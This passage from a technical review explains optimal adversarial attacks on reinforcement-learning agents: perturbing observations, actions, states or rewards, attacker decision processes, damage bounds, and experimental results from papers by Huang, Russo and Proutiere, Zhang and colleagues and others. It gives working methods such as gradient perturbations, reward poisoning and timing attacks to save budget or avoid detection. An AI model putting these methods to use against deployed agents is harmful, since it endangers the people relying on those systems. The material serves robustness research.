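# Optimal attacks on reinforcement-learning agents by a single coordinating attacker: formulations and budgets

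## Markov decision processes, learned policies and what an attacker can change

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Such agents play video games, control robots and steer simulated cars. An adversarial attack deliberately alters what passes between the agent and its surroundings, such as a sensor reading or a motor command, so that the agent does something it would not otherwise have done. The earliest such attacks, from 2017, aimed to do large damage in the current moment, as McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. But an agent's actions have consequences many steps later, and an attacker who understands those consequences can plan for them. Researchers who study optimal attacks try to determine how much harm the best such plan can do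 when one attacker makes all the decisions and has limited means.

The agent under attack is the victim. The attacker is the single planner who chooses every change, and each change is a perturbation.

### The decision process

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's usual textbook, give it a chapter of its own, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Its parts are these:

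- The state is a description of the present situation that includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Its symbol is s, or sₜ at time step t.
- An action is one of the choices open to the agent in that state: a, or aₜ.
- A transition is the move to the next state s′, which may involve chance. Its probability, P(s′ | s, a), depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.
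- The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action: rₜ at step t, and R(s, a) on average.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size, and the discounted total is the return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- A policy is a rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state: π(a | s). A policy without chance names one action per state, π(s).
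- The value V of a state is the return to expect from there on under the policy: V(s) = E(G | s₀ = s).
- The action value Q is the return to expect from taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

If the action in Q is the one the policy would take, Q equals V. This gives the Bellman equation, which has V on both sides and is solved to find the policy's value.

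In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets the discount factor γ by supposing that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, that probability is one in ten, so the interaction lasts about ten steps on average. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

In a small problem, the policy fits in a table. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs action probabilities, and training adjusts its weights until the return is high. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the same observation always yields the same probabilities. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such perturbations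 can often reduce a highly accurate model to random guessing. An attack on an image classifier causes one wrong label, but an agent's wrong action also leads to a different next state, where the attacker can perturb the input again. This compounding over the run, absent from ordinary supervised learning, is a recurring theme of the literature that *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews.

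### A robot on a track

An example is a robot with two states, track and ledge, and two actions, driving forward and turning. On the track, driving forward earns 1 and keeps the robot there, while turning earns 1.2 and moves it onto the ledge. On the ledge, neither action earns anything. Turning returns the robot to the track, and driving forward makes it fall, which ends all reward.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q under the best policy |
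|---|---|---|---|---|
| track | forward | 1 | track | 10 |
| track | turn | 1.2 | ledge | 9.3 |
| ledge | turn | 0 | track | 9 |
| ledge | forward | 0 | end | 0 |

Following Sutton and Barto, we treat "end" as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward, so its value is 0. The other entries need a short calculation, for which we set γ to 0.9 and use the policy that goes forward on the track and turns on the ledge.

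V(track) = 1 + 0.9 × V(track), so 0.1 × V(track) = 1 and V(track) = 10.

V(ledge) = 0 + 0.9 × V(track) = 9.

Q(track, turn) = 1.2 + 0.9 × V(ledge) = 1.2 + 8.1 = 9.3.

A single turn on the track gives the robot 0.2 more reward immediately but reduces its long-run return by 0.7. The robot spends the next step on the ledge, where it earns nothing instead of the 1 it would have earned on the track, a loss of 0.9 after discounting. The other action does not beat the policy's own in either state (9.3 against 10 on the track, 0 against 9 on the ledge), and in an MDP that is enough to make the policy optimal. A robot that considered only immediate reward would wrongly choose to turn, since 1.2 is more than 1.

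### Four places to interfere

McMahan and colleagues split each time step into four moments. At each of them something passes between the victim and the environment, and the attacker can replace it:

1. The true state. The attacker replaces s with another state, and the observation, the reward and the next state all follow from the replacement. Somebody shoves the robot off the track and onto the ledge.
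2. The observation. The victim acts on a false reading while the environment carries on from the true state. The robot stands on the track and its sensor reports "ledge".
3. The action. The victim issues one command and the environment receives another. The robot's controller sends "forward" and the wheels get "turn".
4. The reward. The victim receives a false number, and the state moves on as it would have done. The robot earns 1 and its log shows 0.

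In a plain MDP the agent observes the true state, but an attack through the second channel can make the observation differ from the state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The car drives into a wall because the coordinates are wrong, even though its actual position hasn't been altered. The partially observable MDP, an older model for agents with imperfect sensors, assigns fixed probabilities to the possible readings. Zhang and colleagues point out that such probabilities cannot describe an attacker who deliberately picks the worst reading.

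Now suppose the attacker swaps the robot's two observations. The robot starts on the track, receives "ledge", turns, and earns 1.2. It is now on the ledge, receives "track", drives forward, and earns nothing more. The policy and the rules of the world are unchanged, but the total reward falls from 10 to 1.2, even though the first false observation alone earned the robot an extra 0.2. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example with a similar swap, in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing.

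An observation attack can cause an action only if the policy takes that action on some reading the attacker can fake, whereas an action attack can impose commands the policy would never issue. Both attacks can make the robot take the same actions, because its policy already uses both of the available actions. Reward attacks do harm only while the agent is still learning, because a finished policy π(a | s) does not take rewards as input.

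How an attacker could reach these channels depends on the machine. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) suggests malicious software in the program that processes camera images, interference with a wireless link between robot and computer, and a flaw in a Bluetooth connection that carries commands to a motor. It also considers changes to the environment's dynamics, such as a different road surface or a shift in a robot's mass, which alter the transition probabilities instead of the current state. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most published attacks target observations or the environment, and relatively few target rewards or actions. Other attackers bypass all four channels and steal or rewrite the policy network's parameters. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State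 Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples of both.

### What "all-knowing" and "coordinating" assume

A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy, the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, and the true state at every step. It knows the probability of each possible next state, but not which one will occur.

The meanings of "white-box" and "black-box" vary between papers. For Xiao and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of the policy network. For Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, it has full information about the MDP. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it knows both the MDP and the learner. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and learns from observed behaviour, and the term covers an even wider range of cases. In *Advantage-based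 Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker can practise in the undisturbed environment and builds a substitute for the victim's policy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), it prepares using only recordings of the task, which need not show the victim.

"Coordinating" means that one planner chooses every perturbation, at every step and for every victim, to serve one goal, so perturbations don't conflict and there are no communication delays between attackers. The goal is usually to minimise the victim's expected return, although McMahan and colleagues also allow for others, such as making the victim follow a policy the attacker chooses. In either case the attacker observes states, chooses actions and has an objective to maximise, so its problem is also an MDP, called the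 attack MDP.

Few real attackers come close to this. Most published attacks need real-time access to the agent. For that reason, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) considers an attacker who can only make a static change to the environment. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual model of small, bounded perturbations is "highly limited", and they doubt that real adversaries have much financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

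They still justify the worst-case assumption partly by Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A system that survives a white-box attacker also survives less informed attackers with the same means, but the reverse does not hold. McMahan and colleagues add that a defence against one particular attack only leads attackers to devise another, in an endless cycle.

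The other argument doesn't assume a real attacker. Random testing seldom finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary searches for it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues likewise use their adversary to represent the worst possible sensor error. If the best attack within some limits reduces the robot's expected return to 8, no accident within the same limits can reduce it further.

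That guarantee holds only if the attack is the best possible one. Researchers usually cannot compute the best attack on a large network, so they use the strongest one they can find. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, for language models, a failed attack proves little because the search may have missed damaging inputs, so the measured robustness is only an upper bound on the true robustness. A successful attack can also be hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues hold that a system which fails against small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This seems less certain for a planned attack on an agent, which may depend on perfect control over dozens of consecutive steps.

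### Finished policies and learning agents

A test-time attack targets a trained policy without changing its weights, so the policy performs as well as before once the attack ends. Poisoning interferes with training, so the agent learns a bad policy and keeps it after the attack ends. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between the training and deployment stages in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

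Suppose the robot is still learning, and the attacker reports a reward of 2 instead of 1.2 whenever the robot turns on the track. Turning now appears to be worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, more than the 10 from driving forward, so a robot that learns correctly from the false rewards will learn to turn every time. Its true return is then about 6.3. An attacker can also mislead a learner by changing its actions. In Liu and Lai's white-box attack, the attacker replaces some of the learner's actions with others so that the attacker's target policy looks optimal to the learner.

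### Kinds of budget

Zhang and colleagues observe that the problem can become trivial if the attacker can make any state look like any other. Limits on the attacker make the problem interesting, and different limits restrict different quantities.

A per-step budget limits the size of each perturbation. For example, the thumb may add at most 20 grams to any one weighing. Zhang and colleagues express this limit through a perturbation set B(s), which contains everything the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s, typically readings within the sensor's normal error. With numerical observations, the limit is usually a single number, ε, but its meaning depends on how one measures size. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, no single coordinate of the observation may move by more than ε. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack*, where "state perturbation" means a change to the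 observation, ε limits the overall length of the change. If an observation has 100 coordinates and each moves by ε, the overall length is 10ε, so the same ε can allow a much larger change under the first definition than under the second. The track robot has no small perturbations, so its limit depends only on whether B(track) includes "ledge".

An episode budget limits the number or total cost of perturbations over a run, so the attacker has to choose which ones to make. Zhang and colleagues mention an early case, by Lin and colleagues, in which the attacker may attack at only some of the time steps.

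A detection budget limits how far the statistics of what the victim sees may depart from normal. An inspector who compares a day's weights with the usual ones can catch a thumb that always presses the scale the same way, even when each weighing is within tolerance. The robot would be easy to guard this way. Without an attacker, it starts on the track and never leaves, so one "ledge" reading after a forward move proves that something is wrong.

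An attack budget for a whole run can be hard or expected. A hard budget limits every run, while an expected budget limits only the average over runs. If each day is a run and the budget is five cheated customers, a shopkeeper under a hard budget can never cheat more than five in a day. Under an expected budget, the shopkeeper may cheat ten on a crowded Saturday and make up for it by cheating no one on a quiet day. Any attack that stays within a hard budget also stays within an expected budget of the same size, so the best attack under the expected budget does at least as much damage. A policy that withstands that attack also withstands every attack within the hard budget.

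## 2017 to 2020: from one-step perturbations to a planned attack

The first attacks on trained agents used a method for fooling image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to agents that play Atari games from the screen image. This is an observation attack, in which the attacker alters the pixels before they reach the policy network.

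### The gradient step

The method is the fast gradient sign method, and it is easiest to understand for a linear function. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the attacker could change each input by at most ε. The output rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

η = ε · sign(w)

Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. The Atari policies take four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

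A neural network isn't linear, but over a small distance its gradient describes it fairly well. The attacker therefore picks a loss J, computes how J changes with each input, and takes one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

For a classifier, J measures how far the output is from the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assume that the victim plays well and use its most probable action a* instead, which gives J = −log π(a* | x). A step that raises J makes the victim less likely to take a*. Some of their victims were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q for every action and always choose the action with the highest estimate. Such a policy has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities, only to compute the perturbation.

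Huang and colleagues tested four games and three training algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. An 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the attack. An attack this small therefore suits someone with access to the software better than someone holding an object up to the camera. When the researchers limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel, the best perturbation in one Pong frame was a fake ball below the real one.

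Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the same step on Pong and compared it with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while much smaller gradient perturbations succeeded. They also tried attacking only when the victim expected a high return, an early version of the timing problem in later work on episode budgets.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected to using a loss that makes the best action less likely, because this does not necessarily make the worst action more likely. For example, a driver who fails to brake may coast, which is much less serious than accelerating. They defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the victim more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The attacker minimises −log π(a_w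 | x), where a_w is that action.

Their attacker then tries several step lengths along the gradient, checks which action the victim would take on each altered observation, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest Q in the true state. In tests on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car out of a valley, this attack did more damage than that of Huang and colleagues. So did a simpler version that chose among random perturbations in the same way. Since the simpler version used no gradient, much of the improvement probably came from using Q to choose the perturbation.

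### What the one-step attacks leave out

The loss that Huang and colleagues used contains no rewards or transitions, so it measures only how much the perturbation disturbs the victim's current choice. The lowest-Q attack does account for later rewards, because Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and then following the victim's own policy. But Q(s, a) assumes no interference after that first action, so it is the wrong forecast for an attacker that intends to strike again at the next step.

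*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) calls this the pessimistic assumption because it supposes that the attack will achieve little. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) describes such attacks as first-order approximations of an optimal attack. To find the optimal attack, the attacker has to evaluate the policy that the victim will follow under attack.

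### The attacker's own decision process

Russo and Proutiere treat the attacker as an agent in its own right. One time step under attack runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker sees s.
2. The attacker picks a state ŝ from the perturbation set B(s) and shows it to the victim. For Russo and Proutiere, B(s) contains every state within distance ε of s.
3. The victim draws an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
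4. The environment draws the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), from the true state s.

The attacker's action in this process is the state it shows, ŝ. The victim's action is just another chance event between the attacker's choice and the next state, and summing over the possible victim actions removes it:

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed:

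R̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) R(s, a)

Both quantities depend only on the current state and the attacker's current choice, which is what an MDP requires. This holds because the victim's policy is fixed and has no memory. If the victim also used its past observations, the attacker's state would have to include whatever the victim remembered.

Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same construction through the state-adversarial MDP, their name for an ordinary MDP together with the sets B(s). They let the attacker choose any state but penalize choices outside B(s) heavily enough that the attacker never gains by making them. For the track robot, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.2, a penalty of more than 12 is enough, because the attacker's total loss from a permitted attack is at most 1.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 12.

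The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the attacker's value in every state is minus the victim's value under attack, and maximising the attacker's value minimises the victim's. An attacker with a different goal needs only a different reward. Russo and Proutiere mention an attacker who steers the victim towards particular states, and one whose reward is the square of the control signal, and who therefore makes a controller waste energy.

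Russo and Proutiere found that the attack MDP simplifies when the victim's policy is deterministic. The attacker has about as many actions as there are states, which makes its problem look much larger than the victim's, but the value of showing ŝ depends only on the action that ŝ triggers. False readings that trigger the same action are therefore equally good. Against a Pong agent with six actions, the attacker has at most six meaningfully different choices per frame, though it still has to find an image within B(s) that triggers the action it wants.

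### Computing the best attack

Let V(s) now stand for the victim's return from state s under the best possible attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator 𝓛, which takes any guess at the values and returns a new one. Applying 𝓛 repeatedly makes the guesses converge to the true values. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that 𝓛 is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together.

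The argument is short. Take two guesses V₁ and V₂ that differ by at most d in any state, and compare the right-hand sides for one particular ŝ. The rewards are the same in both and cancel. What remains is a difference between two averages of future values, which is at most d, multiplied by γ. So for each ŝ the two results differ by at most γd. The smallest entries of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries, so the minima also differ by at most γd:

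max |𝓛V₁ − 𝓛V₂| ≤ γ · max |V₁ − V₂|

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, an operator with this property has exactly one fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to that point from any start. Each application multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 applications reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial size.

The best attack is also stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every time step, and deterministic, meaning it always shows the same ŝ in the same state. Randomising doesn't help the attacker, because a random choice between two readings is worth the average of their values, which is never below the smaller one. Changing the rule over time doesn't help either, because the state already contains everything that affects the future, so the best reading on the first visit to a state is still the best on every later visit. Zhang and colleagues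 start by assuming an attacker of this kind, and their reduction to an ordinary MDP then shows that the assumption doesn't weaken the attack.

All of this depends on the victim's policy staying fixed. If the victim could notice a repeated trick, the attacker would have a reason to vary it. If the number of perturbations were limited, the state would also have to include the remaining budget. The victim's problem is harder than the attacker's, since Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no policy that is best in every state against the optimal attacker.

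### The robot under attack

Suppose the attacker can show the track robot either reading in either state, so that B(track) and B(ledge) both contain "track" and "ledge". The robot drives forward when it reads "track" and turns when it reads "ledge", so the attacker can trigger either action in either state.

An attacker that minimises the immediate reward compares a reward of 1 for driving forward with 1.2 for turning. Because 1 is lower, it leaves the robot's observation unchanged, and it does the same at every later step. The robot therefore stays on the track and collects its full reward of 10.

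The planner applies the Bellman operator, here starting from a guess of 0 everywhere. In each state it takes the smaller of two numbers.

| Round | On the track: show "track" | On the track: show "ledge" | V(track) | On the ledge: show "ledge" | On the ledge: show "track" | V(ledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |

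In round 1 all future values are still 0, so the planner makes the same choice as the attacker who considers only the immediate reward. In round 2 the track has a nonzero value, because a robot left there can collect more reward later. The planner now swaps the two readings, as in the earlier example, even though the first false reading gives the robot an extra 0.2. Round 3 changes nothing, so the values are final and the robot keeps 1.2 of its 10.

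The attacker needs very little foresight to prefer the lure. If it discounted the future by its own factor g, the robot would get 1/(1 − g) if never attacked and 1.2 if lured, so the lure would be better for the attacker whenever g exceeds 1/6.

The effect of each false reading also depends on the other. If the attacker can lie only on the ledge, it does no harm, because the robot never goes there. If it can lie only on the track, the robot turns onto the ledge and back forever, and its return falls to about 6.3. If it can lie in both places, the return falls to 1.2. Adding the damage from the two separate perturbations gives 3.7, less than half of the 8.8 they cause together.

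An attacker who follows the lowest-Q rule also succeeds. In the robot's own table, turning on the track is worth 9.3 and driving forward is worth 10, while on the ledge driving forward is worth 0 and turning is worth 9. This attacker therefore lies in both states and leaves the robot with 1.2. The table's value of 9.3 for turning on the track is far too high, since that turn is worth only 1.2 under this attack, but the attacker needs only the ranking of the actions, which happens to be right. The attack on the preferred action also works, because the robot has only two actions and the one it doesn't prefer is therefore the worst.

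### Where the lowest-Q rule fails

Russo and Proutiere compared the three kinds of attack on a six-by-six grid, small enough to solve exactly. The victim loses 1 per step until it reaches the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the attacker can show it either its true cell or a neighbouring one. The best attack, which is planned, stops the victim from ever reaching either corner from 27 of the 34 starting cells. The lowest-Q attack does so from 26 of those 27, and from the other the victim reaches a corner in five steps. An attack that makes the victim's preferred action as unlikely as possible succeeds from only 10 starting cells.

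The rule can fail more seriously than in one cell out of 34. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a grid with one terminal cell that gives a reward of +1 and another that gives −1. The routes to both pass through the same cell, where the victim has to move right. An attacker who always disturbs the victim's preferred action pushes it off this route and so keeps it away from the −1 cell. The best attacker lets the victim move right there and attacks afterwards. The lowest-Q rule should also push the victim off the route, since moving right has the highest Q for an undisturbed victim.

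The robot example illustrates this with two changes. Suppose the robot starts at a gate, where driving forward leads to the track and turning leaves it at the gate, both for a reward of 0, and suppose falling off the ledge gives a reward of −5. The robot's Q-values at the gate are 9 for driving forward and 8.1 for turning, so the lowest-Q attacker shows it "ledge" to make it turn. The attacker repeats this at every step, so the robot stays at the gate forever with a return of 0. The planner leaves the observation at the gate unchanged, and the robot drives onto the track. There it collects 1.2 and falls at the next step, for a return of 1.2 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.3, or −2.97 seen from the gate. The lowest-Q attacker therefore does less harm than the planner, even though it perturbs every observation and the planner leaves one unchanged.

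### How smoothness limits the damage

Even the best attack should achieve little if a false reading hardly changes what the victim does, and both groups turned this idea into a bound. They measure the change in behavior with the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a reading makes the victim turn 1% of the time instead of never, the distance is 0.01. Let α be the largest distance over all states and all permitted readings, and let no reward exceed R in absolute value.

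Russo and Proutiere start with a single step. The attack moves at most a share α of the probability from one action to another, and the outcome of any action, now and later, is at most R + γ·max|V| in size. One attacked step therefore costs at most 2α(R + γ·max|V|). The loss from all later steps is at most the overall loss again, discounted by γ. Writing D for the largest loss in any state gives D ≤ 2α(R + γ·max|V|) + γD, and so

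D ≤ 2α(R + γ·max|V|) / (1 − γ)

In conference slides, Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, simplify this to 2Rα/(1 − γ)², which is the same number when the victim's value is as high as it can be. Zhang and colleagues use a general result about the difference between two policies and obtain

D ≤ 2αR [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the highest possible return is 10, and the two bounds limit the loss to 2.0 and 1.82. If no permitted reading shifts more than 1% of the victim's action probability, a victim that earns 10 without an attack keeps at least 8 against any attacker within the limit.

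The second bound is slightly too small if rewards can be negative. For example, a state might have two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 and stays there, and another that gives −1 and leads to a state that gives −1 at every step from then on. A victim that always takes the first action has a value of 10. If the attacker can make it take the second action 1% of the time, its value drops to about 8.165. This loss of 1.835 exceeds the bound of 1.82. The proof seems to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and restoring it raises the second bound to 2.0 as well.

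Both bounds soon become useless as α grows. The first reaches 10, the victim's entire return, at α = 0.05, and the second reaches it at about α = 0.055. At γ = 0.99, the value Russo and Proutiere used in their experiments, the first bound is useless once α reaches 0.005.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The simulation lemma concerns a different question, the error from evaluating a policy in a slightly wrong model of the world, but the mathematics is the same: an attack also replaces one random process with a slightly different one. The usual proof lets a fresh share α of the probability go astray at every step. After enough steps, more than all of it has gone astray, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share that is still on its original course, which is at least (1 − α)ᵗ after t steps. Applied to an attack,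 with rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − α)/(1 − γ(1 − α))

| Largest change α | Russo and Proutiere | Zhang and colleagues | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9.1 | 3.45 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 18.2 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 200 | 182 | 10 |

No better bound in terms of α alone is possible, because a victim that earns 1 per step, and that the attacker can send to a worthless state with probability α, loses exactly this much. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still states the older linear form as a standard lemma.

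Even the tight bound is uninformative for a policy that always takes its top-rated action, as the track robot and every DQN agent do. Zhang and colleagues note that the distance for such a policy is either 0 or 1. If a single permitted reading changes the action in a single state, α equals 1 and the bound allows the loss of everything. The bounds also treat every state as if it were as vulnerable as the worst one, so they rate a policy that is easy to fool only in states it seldom visits as no safer than one that is easy to fool everywhere. They are more useful as a reason to train smoother policies, which is how Zhang and colleagues used theirs, than as an estimate of what an attacker can do.

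### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Applying the Bellman operator to every state is infeasible in large problems, so Russo and Proutiere trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker observed the true states and the victim's rewards but not the victim's policy, so the attack is black-box. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions, because the attacker's action is a perturbation, a list of small numbers. The final layer of the attacker's network shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

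The baseline was the lowest-Q gradient attack, the strongest of the earlier attacks. Both the baseline and the trained attacker used ε = 0.05. Some victims used DRQN, a version of DQN with a memory of earlier observations. The table shows the average loss of discounted reward when the trained attacker faced the victim it had trained against.

| Task | Victim's training | Gradient attack | Trained attack |
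|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| MountainCar | DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| CartPole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| CartPole | DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous controls | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous controls | DDPG | none (a gain of 0.4%) | 17.9% |

The trained attack did more damage in all six comparisons, and the gap was widest for the DQN victim on MountainCar, at about 35 percentage points. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the victim would have seemed safe if evaluated with the gradient attack alone. Victims with memory lost less, as did victims on the continuous version of MountainCar. Russo and Proutiere attribute the smaller losses on continuous MountainCar to smoother policies, which is consistent with their bound, though the two versions of the task also differ in other ways.

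They also conclude that a trained attack transfers well to other victims. Their CartPole results support this, with an average loss of 16.8% over all three DQN victims. The evidence is weaker for MountainCar, where the loss fell from 49.9% on the practice victim to an average of 28.5% over the three, evidently because the attack relied partly on behavior specific to the practice victim's network.

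Knowing the victim's policy helped the attacker learn. In another MountainCar test, an undisturbed victim averaged −103, where −200 is the worst possible score. The one-step gradient attack lowered this to −135 and the trained attack to −163. When the trained attacker explored partly along the victim's gradient, as suggested by the one-step attack, instead of purely at random, the score fell to −174.

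Russo and Proutiere reduced the Pong image to four numbers: the vertical position of each paddle and the two coordinates of the ball. The attacker could shift one of these by one pixel per step. After about 500 games of training, a victim that had been winning with the maximum score was losing by almost the maximum margin. They warn against comparing this directly with the result of Huang and colleagues, whose attacker altered every pixel of four frames at each step.

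Zhang and colleagues defined the optimal attacker in 2020 but did not compute it for their neural-network victims. They improved the one-step attacks instead, and their results show how much a measurement of robustness depends on the attacker's estimate of Q. Pattanaik and colleagues' formula for continuous actions wrongly rated the triggered action in the state shown to the victim, although the action takes effect in the true state. For victims whose training produces only V and no Q, the common workaround was to show the victim the reading with the lowest V. But a low V means that the reading depicts a bad state, not that it will make the victim choose a bad action. Against the track robot, such an attacker would always show "ledge". The robot would then turn back to safety whenever it really was on the ledge, and would keep 6.3 instead of 1.2.

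One of the new attacks, Robust Sarsa, learns its own Q for the fixed victim from the victim's behavior and penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. The other, maximal action difference, uses no value function and searches for the reading that changes the victim's action distribution most. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a standard victim scored 3,168 undisturbed, 1,799 under the lowest-V attack, 1,505 under maximal action difference and 779 under Robust Sarsa. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the lowest-V attack did not lower the score (5,495 against 5,271 undisturbed), while Robust Sarsa cut it to 1,036.

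In 2021, Qiaoben and colleagues compared attacks on four simulated robots. On Hopper, a trained attack called "optimal" reduced the victim's score to 637 points, and their own method reduced it to 112.

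## 2017 to 2026: spending a limited budget over an episode

An attacker who may perturb every observation only has to decide what to show the victim. An attacker with an episode budget also has to decide when, because a perturbation it uses now is not available later. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. At each step t of an episode with L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and a switch bₜ, which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. It tries to minimise the victim's expected return subject to

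b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where Γ is the largest permitted number of attacks. The switches alone have 2ᴸ possible settings, so Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead of solving the problem.

### Attacking when the victim strongly prefers one action

In Pong, it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is far from its paddle, and a trained policy gives all actions similar probabilities. When the ball is close, the policy strongly favors one action. Lin and colleagues measure this preference by the gap between the most and the least probable action:

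c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

Their attacker strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN victim, it first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the Q-value. To strike, it looks for a change of less than 0.007 per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, that makes the victim take its least preferred action.

Lin and colleagues tried different thresholds on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The threshold does not enforce Γ, because the number of attacks depends on how often c(s) exceeds β in a given run. The 25% is therefore a measured average rather than a limit imposed on the attacker.

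An attacker following the rule can also miss the first step of a lure. On the track, the robot's Q-values are 10 and 9.3, so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and c is 0.34. On the ledge, the Q-values are 9 and 0, and c is almost 1. An attacker with β = 0.5 would therefore lie only on the ledge, where the robot never goes, and do no damage. With β = 0.3, the attacker lies in both places and the robot keeps 1.2.

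A second attack by Lin and colleagues does plan ahead. The attacker picks a target state, predicts future video frames with a neural network, samples 2,000 action sequences and chooses one that should bring the game close to the target. It then perturbs the observation to make the agent take the first action, and plans again. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. But the attacker perturbs every observation, so the method does not save attacks.

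### One to five critical steps

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction to choose when to attack. In their critical point attack, the attacker predicts the state the victim will reach in M steps if left alone. It also predicts the state the victim would reach after the same M steps under each possible sequence of N forced actions. The attacker rates these states with a danger score, which it has to define for each task. If a forced sequence changes the score by more than a threshold Δ, the attacker carries it out.

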